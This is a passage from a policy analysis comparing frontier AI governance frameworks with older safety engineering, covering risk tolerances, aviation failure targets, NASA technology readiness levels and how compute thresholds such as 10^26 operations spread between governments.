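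Some parts of AI frameworks come from corporate governance rather than engineering. The EU's Code suggests a board committee to oversee risk, an executive who monitors risk but does not run product development, and an internal audit team. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends much the same structure and traces it to rules for listed companies and banks. The yearly audit in Illinois's S.B. 315 also resembles a management-system audit, because it covers the developer's procedures and does not have to include tests of the developer's models.

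### Where the transfer fails

Ziosi and colleagues go through the risk management process step by step and identify 39 open problems in applying it to frontier AI. They label all but one according to whether scientists lack a consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies and regulators have not carried out an accepted method properly.

| Stage | Conflict with established risk management | Poor implementation | No scientific consensus |
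|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Identification | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Analysis | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mitigation | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 8 |

The counts don't show which stage is in the worst condition because, as Ziosi and colleagues warn, an area may have few entries when people understand it too poorly to state its problems. But five of the eight gaps in scientific consensus concern analysis, the stage of working out how large a risk is. For example, researchers disagree about how to make tests of a model predict its real-world effects.

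The largest category, conflict with established risk management, combines two situations that need different remedies: AI companies have departed from a standard they could follow more closely, or the standard does not suit AI.

A hazard and operability study is an example of the second. A team takes each part of a chemical plant and asks what would happen if there were "no", "more" or "less" of something, such as coolant in a pipe. This works because the plant has a known design and a manageable number of pipes. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of parts and flows, and some of its risks depend on how millions of people react to it.

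Safe design does not transfer easily either. The nearest equivalent is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that this can work for complex knowledge in science and engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Guide 51 ranks early measures above later ones because they are more reliable, but an AI developer therefore cannot assume that they will be.

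The use of "marginal risk" is closer to a departure from good practice. Many AI developers ask how much risk a model adds compared with a baseline, which may be their previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe. If an AI developer instead accepts any model that is at most 5% riskier than the last, the risk could be 63% higher after ten models (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every model passed. A fixed limit on risk would prevent this gradual increase.

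### The case for borrowing more

Campos and colleagues think that AI developers should adopt many more practices from other industries. They found that company safety frameworks generally did not cite the literature on risk management and departed from it without a clear reason. In particular, the companies had not said how much risk they would tolerate. The missing citations and unexplained departures weaken the case that the frameworks came directly from ISO standards, even where the steps are similar.

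The proposal starts with a risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly chance of a certain amount of damage. Developers then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a measurable target for safeguards. Any two of these determine the third. For a given tolerance, a more capable model needs better safeguards. If the developer cannot improve the safeguards, it has to limit the model's capabilities or stop development.

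Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model solves 60% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Experts would have to estimate how puzzle scores relate to real attacks, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge is hard to do with current methods.

Some researchers also look to older industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes those who draw on nuclear regulation for domestic AI safety as quite optimistic that proven methods can be adapted. Aviation is a good test of that optimism because it has one of the clearest numerical limits.

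### A failure target for aircraft and for AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely to less than one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can check this by flying one aircraft until it fails. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts.

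Suppose either of two systems can control the aircraft, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁹. But if one in every hundred failures of the first system also disables the second, perhaps because they share a power supply, the probability is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times worse than the target. Engineers can look for the shared power supply in the design and use records from tests and earlier flights to estimate how often it fails.

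Now suppose a regulator wants a similar limit for a new AI model, allowing it to help someone carry out a cyberattack costing $500 million at most once in 1,000 years. The developer would have to estimate how many people will try, how often they will get past the safeguards, how much the model will add to what they could do without it, and how often the attack will succeed. The developer can measure only part of this before release.

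The safeguards are the easiest part to test. If testers make 10,000 independent attempts to get past them and all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate for such attempts is below about 3 in 10,000. But if users make a million similar attempts after release, as many as 300 could still succeed. The test also does not show whether any of those successes would lead to a serious attack.

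Attackers also don't have to use the testers' methods. A cable fails through wear, but an attacker can keep trying new prompts until one works and then share it with thousands of others. Their attempts would then succeed for the same reason, much as two aircraft systems fail together when they share a power supply. Here, though, the developer may not know about the weakness until someone uses it.

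Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. The results are good evidence that safeguards fail, but not good evidence of how often those failures cause harm, because the participants were competing in a contest rather than committing crimes. Data from one model may also be a poor guide to the next, which can have different abilities and safeguards.

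The difficulty is greatest for misuse of general-purpose models, because there is no fixed set of cases from which to calculate a failure rate, and people can change their methods to get around safeguards. By contrast, a hospital that uses AI to look for tumours can compare the software's answers on 10,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses and calculate how many tumours it missed. For high-risk systems like this, Article 9 requires providers to test against "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance, but gives no figures.

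Researchers have begun to estimate misuse risks anyway. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how AI changes each one and combines the results. Its developers have applied it to nine cybersecurity risks. Such estimates can show which assumption matters most and make it easier to compare safeguards. They are still much less reliable than a failure rate based on years of flights, and an exact figure could make them seem more reliable than they are.

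### What the frameworks borrowed most and least

AI frameworks borrowed the steps of the risk process more than anything else. Governments can agree to identify, analyse and reduce risks without knowing how large they are or deciding how much risk to accept. The steps also fit almost any system, from a toy to a frontier model.

The frameworks borrowed numerical risk tolerances least. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and organisations without existing guidelines are supposed to define a reasonable level themselves. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" but sets no level. Under the EU's Code, developers define their own risk tiers by capability and may express their risk estimates in words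 such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

A lack of data explains only part of this. The FAA's limit is also a decision about how much danger the public should accept, and someone would have to make that decision for AI even with better tests of the models. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators with democratic legitimacy should make it, but that companies should publish their own limits until regulators act.

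Independent oversight is the other part of older safety engineering that AI frameworks have mostly not adopted. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the nominally external assessor, set the audit's scope and could sometimes block publication. Proposed remedies include shared funding, rotating auditors and a legal right to publish critical findings.

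The EU's Code partly achieves this for tests after release. The developer must usually give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can usually delay publication by at most 30 business days. But the developer still sets the criteria for selecting evaluators and makes the initial decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

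## How did readiness levels travel from NASA to AI?

Many AI frameworks don't cite their sources, so it is often hard to prove that one borrowed from an older engineering standard. The technology readiness scale is easier to trace. NASA invented it, and the US military, the European space industry, the EU and finally AI researchers adopted it, mostly saying where they got it. They kept the nine steps more faithfully than the rules for using them.

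### The nine levels and how assessors assign one

The scale runs from an idea to a system in regular use. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* gives the example of the space shuttle's fuel cells, which were at level 9. If an engineer had suggested a major improvement to them, the new idea would have started at level 1, while the original design stayed at 9.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, lists the evidence for each readiness level in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). This table shortens the guide's definitions and its software examples.

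| Level | What the developer has shown | Typical evidence for software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the basic principles | research articles |
| 2 | a concept for an application | analytic studies, small pieces of code |
| 3 | proof that the critical function can work | algorithms running in a laboratory |
| 4 | components that work in a laboratory | a prototype that processes representative data |
| 5 | components that work in a relevant environment | a system design with critical performance requirements |
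| 6 | a prototype that works in a relevant environment | laboratory tests of a near-final version |
| 7 | a prototype that works in the operational environment | measurements against requirements in the field |
| 8 | a finished system that passes its tests | published documentation |
| 9 | a finished system that works in real missions | reports of operational success |

A "relevant" environment reproduces the conditions most likely to cause failure, as a vacuum chamber does for a satellite part. The "operational" environment is the one where the technology will actually be used.

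An assessment has five steps. The organisation plans the work and appoints an independent team, which then selects the critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is new or used in a new way. The team rates each one from test results and other documents, writes a report, and gives it to the people who decide whether the project continues. If the team and the project's manager disagree about a rating, the report should include both views and the evidence for each.

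A group of technologies takes the rating of its least mature member. If three parts of a guidance system are at levels 8, 8 and 4, the group is at level 4, although the average is 6.7. GAO normally considers a technology mature enough to build into a larger system at level 7, or at level 6 where realistic testing is impractical, as it can be in space.

### From spacecraft to weapons

*From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces readiness levels to the checks NASA carried out before every flight. In 1969, when NASA was planning space stations, someone proposed a similar review of whether the technology was ready for such a programme to begin. The NASA researcher Stan Sadin drew up a seven-level scale in 1974 and defined the levels with two colleagues in a 1989 paper.

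By then NASA wanted to develop some technologies before any mission needed them. Earlier attempts to hand new technology over to missions had often failed, and when they succeeded, the technology had usually been close to flight readiness already. Mission managers could use the scale to see how far a technology had come. The level they required depended on the component. Electronics could fly at level 5, while propulsion needed at least level 6 and preferably 7. John Mankins, also at NASA, added levels 8 and 9 and later published examples and typical costs for each level.

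The scale reached the US Department of Defense through its auditor, GAO, which investigated in 1999 why weapons programmes ran late and over budget. GAO's *Best Practices* applied NASA's scale to 23 military and commercial technologies and concluded that programmes were more likely to succeed if their technologies were mature before product development began. According to Héder, GAO found that the department had accepted technologies as immature as level 2, and recommended a minimum of level 7. The department adopted the scale and wrote its own assessment guide, so its suppliers had to learn the scale too. Australia's defence department followed after a review in 2003.

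This is diffusion in the strict sense, because one organisation's choice made the next one's more likely. It shows that a tool can spread through contracts as well as between governments. A company that sold to both NASA and the military had a reason to use the same scale for all its work.

### A European standard, then a funding rule

The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted the scale in the mid-2000s. Its handbook followed NASA's definitions so closely that it reused NASA's drawing of the levels as a thermometer. ESA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)* acknowledges that agencies and companies still interpreted the levels differently. In 2013 ISO published a common version for space systems, ISO 16290, with three examples for each level and a list of the achievements a developer must document. ESA replaced its definitions with the ISO standard, but NASA kept its own.

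The EU's wider use of the scale came from industrial policy. In 2011 an expert group advising the European Commission on "key enabling technologies", such as nanotechnology and photonics, recommended that the EU apply the scale to all its research and development. The group's members represented large industries, and Héder points out that many of their companies already had to use the scale as suppliers to ESA and the military.

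Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, then used the levels to define which projects it would fund. A project on paper-based electronics, for instance, was supposed to start at level 3 and aim for level 5. The programme's health chapter did not use the scale.

| | NASA | US Department of Defense | Horizon 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | choosing technology for missions | deciding what to buy | defining which projects can get funding |
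| Required level | depends on the component | at least 7, preferably 8 or 9 | start and target levels vary by topic |
| Assessment guidance | detailed | detailed | missing in most fields |

The definitions of the levels changed less than their uses. Level 7 was a prototype "in a space environment" for NASA and "in operational environment" for Horizon 2020. Level 9 could now mean competitive manufacturing for an enabling technology. But a product that works may still have no buyers, so Australia's renewable energy agency created a separate six-level index of commercial readiness. The index runs from a hypothetical business proposition to an investment that banks consider routine.

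Héder also argues that the EU overlooked cost and failure. Most Boeing projects reached level 6 before committing a tenth of their total funds. By that ratio, a technology that cost €1 million to bring to level 6 would need at least another €9 million to reach level 9. Horizon 2020's "Fast Track to Innovation" aimed to take projects from about level 6 to level 9 with grants of at most €3 million. Boeing's costs may be a poor guide to software or services, but the EU had no estimates for those fields either.

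NASA also expected many projects to fail. Even if 10% drop out at each of the eight steps from level 1 to level 9, only 43% reach the end. The European expert group treated the gap between research and products as a problem to eliminate and did not say what failure rate would be normal.

Héder predicted that tying funding to readiness levels would cause confusion and abuse. An applicant who needs to be at level 5 has a reason to describe the work as level 5, and in most fields no agreed test could prove otherwise. But hardly any of the projects had ended when he wrote, so he had no data on whether this happened. His documents show that NASA and the EU came to share a vocabulary and a structure, but not thresholds or ways of measuring.

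### Versions for AI

In *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) openly acknowledge their debt to spacecraft engineering. Several of them held posts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory or its Frontier Development Lab. They considered NASA's full process overkill for machine learning, so they wrote a lighter one with ten levels, from 0 to 9. Each level ends in a review, and the reviewers change as the work matures, from just the head of the research team at level 0 to every group with a stake in the system at level 8. A short document, the TRL card, records the data, assumptions and known limits at each stage.

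Their main departure from NASA is that a system is expected to move down as well as up. They call these moves "switchbacks". A team that changes any part of a deployed system has to return to level 7 (where engineers test how the parts work together) or lower. Level 9 also requires monitoring for data drift, where the inputs come to differ from those in the training data, and concept drift, where the right answer for a given input changes.

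*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) adapts readiness levels for national security. It keeps the original scale and adds minimum standards for alignment, justified confidence, governance, data and human readiness. Hypothetical systems with high technology readiness often fell short of these standards. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) reports that some systems at level 9 on the original scale scored as low as 1 on the new one. Because the systems were invented, the results illustrate how the two scales can diverge but not how often they do. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) applies the same five criteria to combat systems.

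More AI versions have appeared since then. Vasquez and colleagues review others for clinical AI, maternal health, companies and public bodies, and add their own, the Unified AI Readiness Level. It shares the abbreviation AIRL with the scale by Browne and colleagues, but the two measure different things. Vasquez and colleagues lower a project's rating for problems such as missing data or unclear legal rights to use it, but they do not rate operators' training. Level numbers also differ between versions. Vasquez and colleagues equate level 5 in the scheme of Lavin and colleagues with level 6 on the original scale.

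### A drone at level 9

Suppose an army's drones use software trained on summer images to spot military vehicles. On real missions from June to August, the software finds 95 of every 100 vehicles, so an assessor rates it at level 9. In December, snow on the ground causes data drift and the software finds only 60 of every 100, although neither the software nor its rating has changed. If the enemy also starts to move troops in civilian vans, that is concept drift, because the software now needs to spot vans that it was previously right to ignore.

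The five criteria of Browne and Bailey would have exposed most of these problems in August.

| Criterion | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to its commanders' aims and rules? | yes, it only reports what it sees |
| Justified confidence | Do tests support trust in all expected conditions? | no, every test took place in summer |
| Governance | Does someone monitor the system, with the power to withdraw it? | no, nobody has this job |
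| Data readiness | Do the training data cover the conditions of use? | no, there are no winter images |
| Human readiness | Do operators know the system's limits? | no, they assume that an empty screen means an empty road |

The drone meets one of the five standards. Browne and Bailey accept that an urgent need may justify fielding a system that only partly meets one criterion, but they would treat a low score on a criterion such as justified confidence as a reason to hold the system back until its developers fixed the problem. Under Lavin and colleagues' scheme, the drone would not have qualified for level 9, because nobody was monitoring for drift. Once the developers retrained it on winter images, it would have to return to level 7 or lower.

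The problem with snow could be blamed on a careless assessor rather than on the original scale. For level 8, GAO asks for test results across the expected range of environmental conditions, so if the army expected to fly in winter, a strict assessor would have stopped at level 7. The complaints about oversight and training still apply to the scale, because a technology can reach level 9 without anyone checking either.

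### Weaknesses and replies

A rating can become outdated even if the technology stays the same. Héder's example is SHA-1, a method of producing digital fingerprints for files. It was once reliable enough for level 9, but by 2015 an attacker could break it with about $100,000 of rented computing power. He argues that a rating for information technology means little without a date and a stated environment. GAO's guide partly meets this objection by treating an assessment as a judgement at one point in time and recommending regular updates, but the levels themselves have no expiry date. NASA's engineers may not have needed one for hardware such as fuel cells, because the physical conditions of space hardly change compared with the attackers and users that information technology faces.

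The scale is also a poor measure of how well parts work together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because some components used metric units and others imperial ones, even though each technology was mature. The rule that the least mature part sets the rating would not have caught this. Engineers have responded by adding more scales, including one for integration. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a guide for US defence projects from a non-profit research organisation, combines technology readiness with four other scales, which cover manufacturing, military requirements, buyers' commitment and troops' willingness to use the product. The extra scales fill real gaps, but using several loses the simplicity of a single number, which was much of the appeal.

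Managers can influence the result by choosing what to rate. In its 2015 assessment of the $126 billion Columbia-class submarine programme, the US Navy left several technologies off its list of critical technologies, and GAO concluded that the Navy had understated the risk. Some experts dislike the standard questionnaires, known as TRL calculators, because they encourage box-ticking, but others value them for making ratings repeatable.

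The effect of the levels' wording is harder to measure. Vasquez and colleagues had a language model rate ten graduate theses on AI and robotics. The average rating was 4.7 with the original scale and 6.2 with a version adapted to AI for the European Commission, which moved two theses from level 4 to level 7. With the researchers' own scale, the average was 4.7 when the model worked alone and 4.5 when a panel of separately instructed models rated the theses. No human experts rated the theses, so the test can't show which version is most accurate, and part of the gap may come from how the model interpreted the instructions. The results do suggest that "level 7" means little unless the reader knows which version the assessor used.

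Some US agencies have played down readiness assessments or questioned their value. GAO replies that assessments reveal risk early enough to act on it, even though they do not remove it. Its best-known case is Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme for 14 weapon systems and a shared network. After nearly five years and $12 billion of development, the programme's critical technologies were still at low readiness levels, and the army later cancelled it. Such cases support the advice to wait for mature technology. They are weaker evidence for the scale itself, because programmes that depend on immature technology are often the most ambitious and might run into trouble however they were rated.

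### Are country readiness assessments descendants?

Country readiness assessments share the word "readiness" with NASA's scale, but their stated methods have other origins. UNESCO based its questionnaire on its recommendation on AI ethics, the DCO drew on existing literature and benchmarks, and the IMF built its index from other institutions' data. None of these methods involves testing a technology in increasingly realistic conditions, which is the core of NASA's scale.

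They are much closer to the indexes of digital government and internet use that appeared in the early 2000s.

| | What it rates | Main evidence | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness level | one technology | test results | the least mature part sets the level |
| UN E-Government Development Index | countries | a survey of online services, national statistics | average of three parts |
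| Network Readiness Index | countries | national statistics, surveys | average of four parts |
| IMF AI index | countries | data from international institutions | average of four parts |
| UNESCO questionnaire | countries | statistics, answers from a national team | no overall score |

A country with IMF component scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.75 overall, so good infrastructure can make up for weak regulation. Under the rule for technology readiness, the same country would get 0.3, its lowest component score.

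The subjects overlap too. The UN index covers online services, telecommunications and human capital, and the AI assessments also cover infrastructure and skills. Oxford Insights originally rated how ready governments were to use AI in public services, which is similar to rating their online services. There may also be some continuity of staff and institutions, since the Portulans Institute, which has reviewed the AI indexes, now publishes the Network Readiness Index. But resemblance doesn't prove that the AI assessments were derived from the earlier indexes, because anyone comparing countries with the available statistics is likely to end up with similar headings.

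The only evidence of descent from NASA's scale is the word "readiness", which more likely came from the World Economic Forum. The Forum was already using the word to rank countries in the first Network Readiness Index, published in 2002.

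## What best explains why governments chose similar structures?

Many parts of AI frameworks came from older safety engineering and had been available for decades. Their availability therefore doesn't explain why several governments wrote frontier rules within about three years of one another, why some of them picked the same compute threshold, or why they left out the numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Other causes, possibly several, must have affected when governments acted and what they chose.

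### The rival explanations

In a widely cited review, Frank Dobbin, Beth Simmons and Geoffrey Garrett (2007) sort the causes of policy diffusion into four mechanisms. Under coercion, a powerful government or organisation makes others adopt a policy. Under competition, a government matches its rivals' rules to keep trade or investment. Under learning, a government sees results elsewhere and changes its mind about what works. Under social construction, officials come to see a policy as proper, often because experts or admired countries endorse it.

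In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike because they face pressure from those they depend on, copy others when uncertain, and employ professionals with shared training and networks. The last two reasons fit AI policy well, since officials had to write rules for a technology with poorly understood risks, and they relied on a small pool of specialists.

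The political scientist Daniel Drezner puts more weight on power. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that governments coordinate regulation effectively only when the largest economies agree. When those economies disagree, they are likely to set rival standards, leaving smaller countries to choose between them.

Frameworks can also be alike without any diffusion between governments, either because they draw on the same earlier source or because governments solved the same problem separately.

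| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Common ancestry in older practice | the shared features already exist in an older standard, which the frameworks cite |
| The same experts and companies | the same names appear in several drafting processes, and the shared features are ones they favour |
| Imitation of early movers | later texts repeat details of a prestigious one before anyone knows whether it works |
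| Learning from results | governments adopt a rule after evidence that it works, and drop rules that fail |
| Competition and market access | rules follow trade ties, and governments avoid being much stricter than their rivals |
| Negotiated harmonisation | texts become more alike after an agreement, mainly among those who signed it |
| Independent answers | frameworks agree where the problem leaves little choice and differ elsewhere |

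Learning from results is the easiest explanation to set aside for now. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, draw on earlier research to distinguish learning, when a government adopts a policy that has proved successful elsewhere, from imitation, when it adopts the policy before such evidence exists. Governor Newsom signed California's S.B. 53 less than two months after the EU's frontier duties began to apply, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act before S.B. 53 had taken effect. Nobody could have known by then whether the earlier rules reduced harm.

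Legislators did learn what kinds of bills could pass. The veto of S.B. 1047 gave them good evidence that a bill with shutdown powers would fail in California. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Political lessons like these can make laws similar without making them better.

### Forced choices and free ones

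Mapmakers have sometimes added a fake street to their maps to catch people who copy them. Two accurate maps of a town will show the same real streets even if the mapmakers worked independently, but a shared fake street is hard to explain without copying.

The same reasoning applies to AI frameworks. A government that wants developers to reduce risks has to ask them to identify the risks first, so ten governments could all require this without any contact with each other. Governments have more freedom in choosing a compute threshold. Suppose a drafter working alone is equally likely to pick 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations. The chance that four such drafters all pick 10²⁶ is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. If copying would almost certainly produce the match, the match is about 256 times as likely under copying as under coincidence.

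That ratio depends on how free the drafters were to choose a different number. If all four wanted a round number just above the training compute of the largest model known in 2023, each might have had an 80% chance of choosing 10²⁶ independently. The chance of all four matching would then be 0.8⁴, or 41%, and copying would make a match only about 2.4 times as likely as independent choice would.

Even a very telling match doesn't show how it came about. Two governments may share a number because one read the other's law, because the same adviser suggested it to both, or because both took it from a third text. Siegmann and Anderljung recommend checking who acted first and then tracing how the influence spread. Dates alone can mislead because a law can influence others while it is still a draft.

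### How one number spread

Such tracing works best for the compute threshold. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. CSIS describes this figure as the reference point for most of the state bills that followed.

The order's wording spread too. Both the order and S.B. 53 use the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so the words "integer or" were not necessary, and their presence in both texts is the clearest sign of copying in these laws.

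The number stayed in use after President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had used it to define "controlled models" in an export-control rule, the AI Diffusion Framework (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's S.B. 1047 had paired it with a cost of at least $100 million. S.B. 53 replaced the cost test with developer revenue of $500 million a year, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts adopted both the number and the revenue test. Drafters could just as easily have chosen $300 million or $1 billion, so the shared revenue figure is further evidence that the states copied California.

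South Korea's case is the best documented, because the government named its sources. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the ministry set the threshold at 10²⁶ in view of "overseas regulatory trends", and gives the American figure as its example. A note lists two precedents, 10²⁵ in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. The federal order was no longer in force by then, so the "U.S. standard" that Korea followed existed mainly in state law.

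Korea therefore knew of both numbers and chose the one that covers fewer models. The ministry says its general approach is to promote AI more than regulate it, with only the minimum necessary requirements, and mentions the growth of the domestic industry. Imitation gave officials a short list of options, and economic interest probably helped them choose. The two explanations, often presented as rivals, seem to apply to different stages of this decision.

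The EU shows that a government can know a precedent and still depart from it. According to CSIS, the American threshold of 10²⁶ became a benchmark for the people negotiating the AI Act's frontier chapter at about the same time. They also adopted a compute threshold, measured in the same unit, but set it ten times lower, at 10²⁵. The American example may have influenced the EU's choice of instrument without determining the level. In Drezner's terms, the two figures look like rival standards, and Korea chose the American one.

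The difference between a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and one of 10²⁶ affects many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed the higher one.

### When the copied number stopped fitting

In December 2026, Anthropic released information that casts doubt on the American threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, reported that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

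His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported S.B. 53, and it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, so the proposal is harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors.

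This history suggests that governments did not arrive at 10²⁶ by separately studying which models were dangerous. If they had, they would probably have disagreed more, or changed the number as training became more efficient. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advised regulators to update such thresholds and combine them with other measures. Most of the frontier texts that CSIS compared allow for updates, but the American figure was the same in 2026 as in 2023. A copied number is easy to adopt, and it is awkward for any one legislature to change once several laws contain it.

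If the states now follow Anthropic's advice, their threshold will match the EU's. The immediate cause would be the San Francisco company's recommendation, though someone comparing only the laws might conclude that the EU had exported its standard. Anthropic knew the EU's figure when it made the recommendation, so the match wouldn't be an independent discovery either.

### The same people and companies

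CSIS thinks the frontier rules evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, through contact among largely the same people. It cites Yoshua Bengio, who publicly supported S.B. 1047 and began his work on the EU's Code of Practice soon after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. It also cites Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned at the time of the veto.

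Many of the same civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, some funded by the same philanthropists, and American state legislators coordinated with one another. Few firms can afford to train frontier models, so Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI also gave their views almost everywhere. CSIS also cites researchers at Oxford, who found in 2025 that company safety frameworks already contained much of what the Code would require.

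These links make it very unlikely that governments invented their structures independently, but they don't show who was responsible for which clause. Bengio wanted outside evaluators, but California and New York removed that requirement from their bills. If shared experts were the main cause, their favourite measures should have survived in more places.

The companies' preferences fit the pattern better. The four duties that all nine texts share are close to what leading developers promised in Seoul in May 2024, before any of the state laws now in force passed. The industry opposed most of the duties that disappeared. CSIS calls the shared measures the minimum the participants could agree on. Experts may have supplied the ideas for a wider range of rules, while companies had more influence over which became law.

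Illinois is an exception because it kept a compulsory audit. Lawmakers also have reasons besides company influence to write existing practice into law. A duty that firms already carry out costs them little to comply with and is clearly feasible, which would appeal to a cautious legislature even without lobbying.

The companies may soon become a more formal common source. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, based on an idea from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. If governments in several countries refer to the body's standards, their rules will be alike because three competing companies wrote those standards.

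### The case for EU influence

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders the "Brussels effect". The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which changed how companies outside Europe handle personal data and inspired laws abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They distinguish a de facto effect, where companies follow EU rules in other markets, from a de jure effect, where other governments adopt similar laws.

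The de facto effect depends on whether it pays to sell one version of a product everywhere. Suppose a company has built hiring software that meets the EU's rules, and keeping a second, non-compliant version for other markets would cost €2 million a year. If the compliant version would earn €1 million a year less in those markets because it is slower or has fewer features, the company should still sell it everywhere. If it would earn €3 million less, the company should keep both.

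This is why Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect to vary. Companies can easily remove a label outside Europe that tells users they are talking to a chatbot. Requirements for risk management and data quality affect a product early in its development, so building two versions would duplicate much more work. They thought a de facto effect was particularly likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which companies already adapt to each country.

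They describe four routes to a de jure effect:

- Governments use the EU's law as a blueprint because they think it will meet their own aims.
- The EU promotes its approach through international bodies.
- Companies that already comply lobby for similar rules at home, so that local competitors bear the same costs.
- The EU attaches conditions to trade or other benefits.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the blueprint route to matter most. The last route helped the GDPR spread, because a country can receive personal data from Europe more easily if the EU considers its data protection adequate. They were unsure how much such conditions would help the AI Act spread.

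Their best evidence concerns vocabulary. The EU's expert group on AI published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and many of the guidelines' concepts went into the OECD's principles, which 42 countries signed and which then influenced a G20 declaration. An industry body in New Zealand wrote that it had drawn on the EU guidelines for its own principles, and a Brazilian legislator called the EU's efforts the main inspiration for changes to a bill. Such acknowledgements are better evidence of influence than resemblance is.

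But even EU member states adopted the EU's wording unevenly. Of the 17 national strategies they published after the guidelines and before the Commission's 2020 white paper, only five explicitly mentioned "trustworthy AI". Siegmann and Anderljung also warn that similar laws alone don't prove EU influence, particularly for AI, where many governments faced the same new problems at once.

### What happened after the AI Act passed

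Vietnam is one of the clearer candidates for a de jure effect. Its first standalone AI law took effect in March 2026 and classifies systems by risk, using concepts like those in the AI Act. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's First Standalone AI Law* calls it "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". The similarity may well come from the EU, but sorting systems by risk is a fairly obvious way to avoid regulating them all equally. A shared definition or an unusual category would be stronger evidence of EU influence.

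Other observers see little copying. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, finds that Peru has passed laws that echo the EU's, while Canada and Brazil have drafted similar ones. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also predicts that the EU will have limited influence on AI rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) instead considers the Act as a case of experimentalist governance, in which authorities set provisional rules and revise them with experience. On that view, the EU may be able to learn from other countries' departures from the Act, so they are not simply failures of EU influence.

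The evidence for companies is suggestive at most. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined disclosures from 2,973 firms and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The foundation considers this an early but not yet broad Brussels effect.

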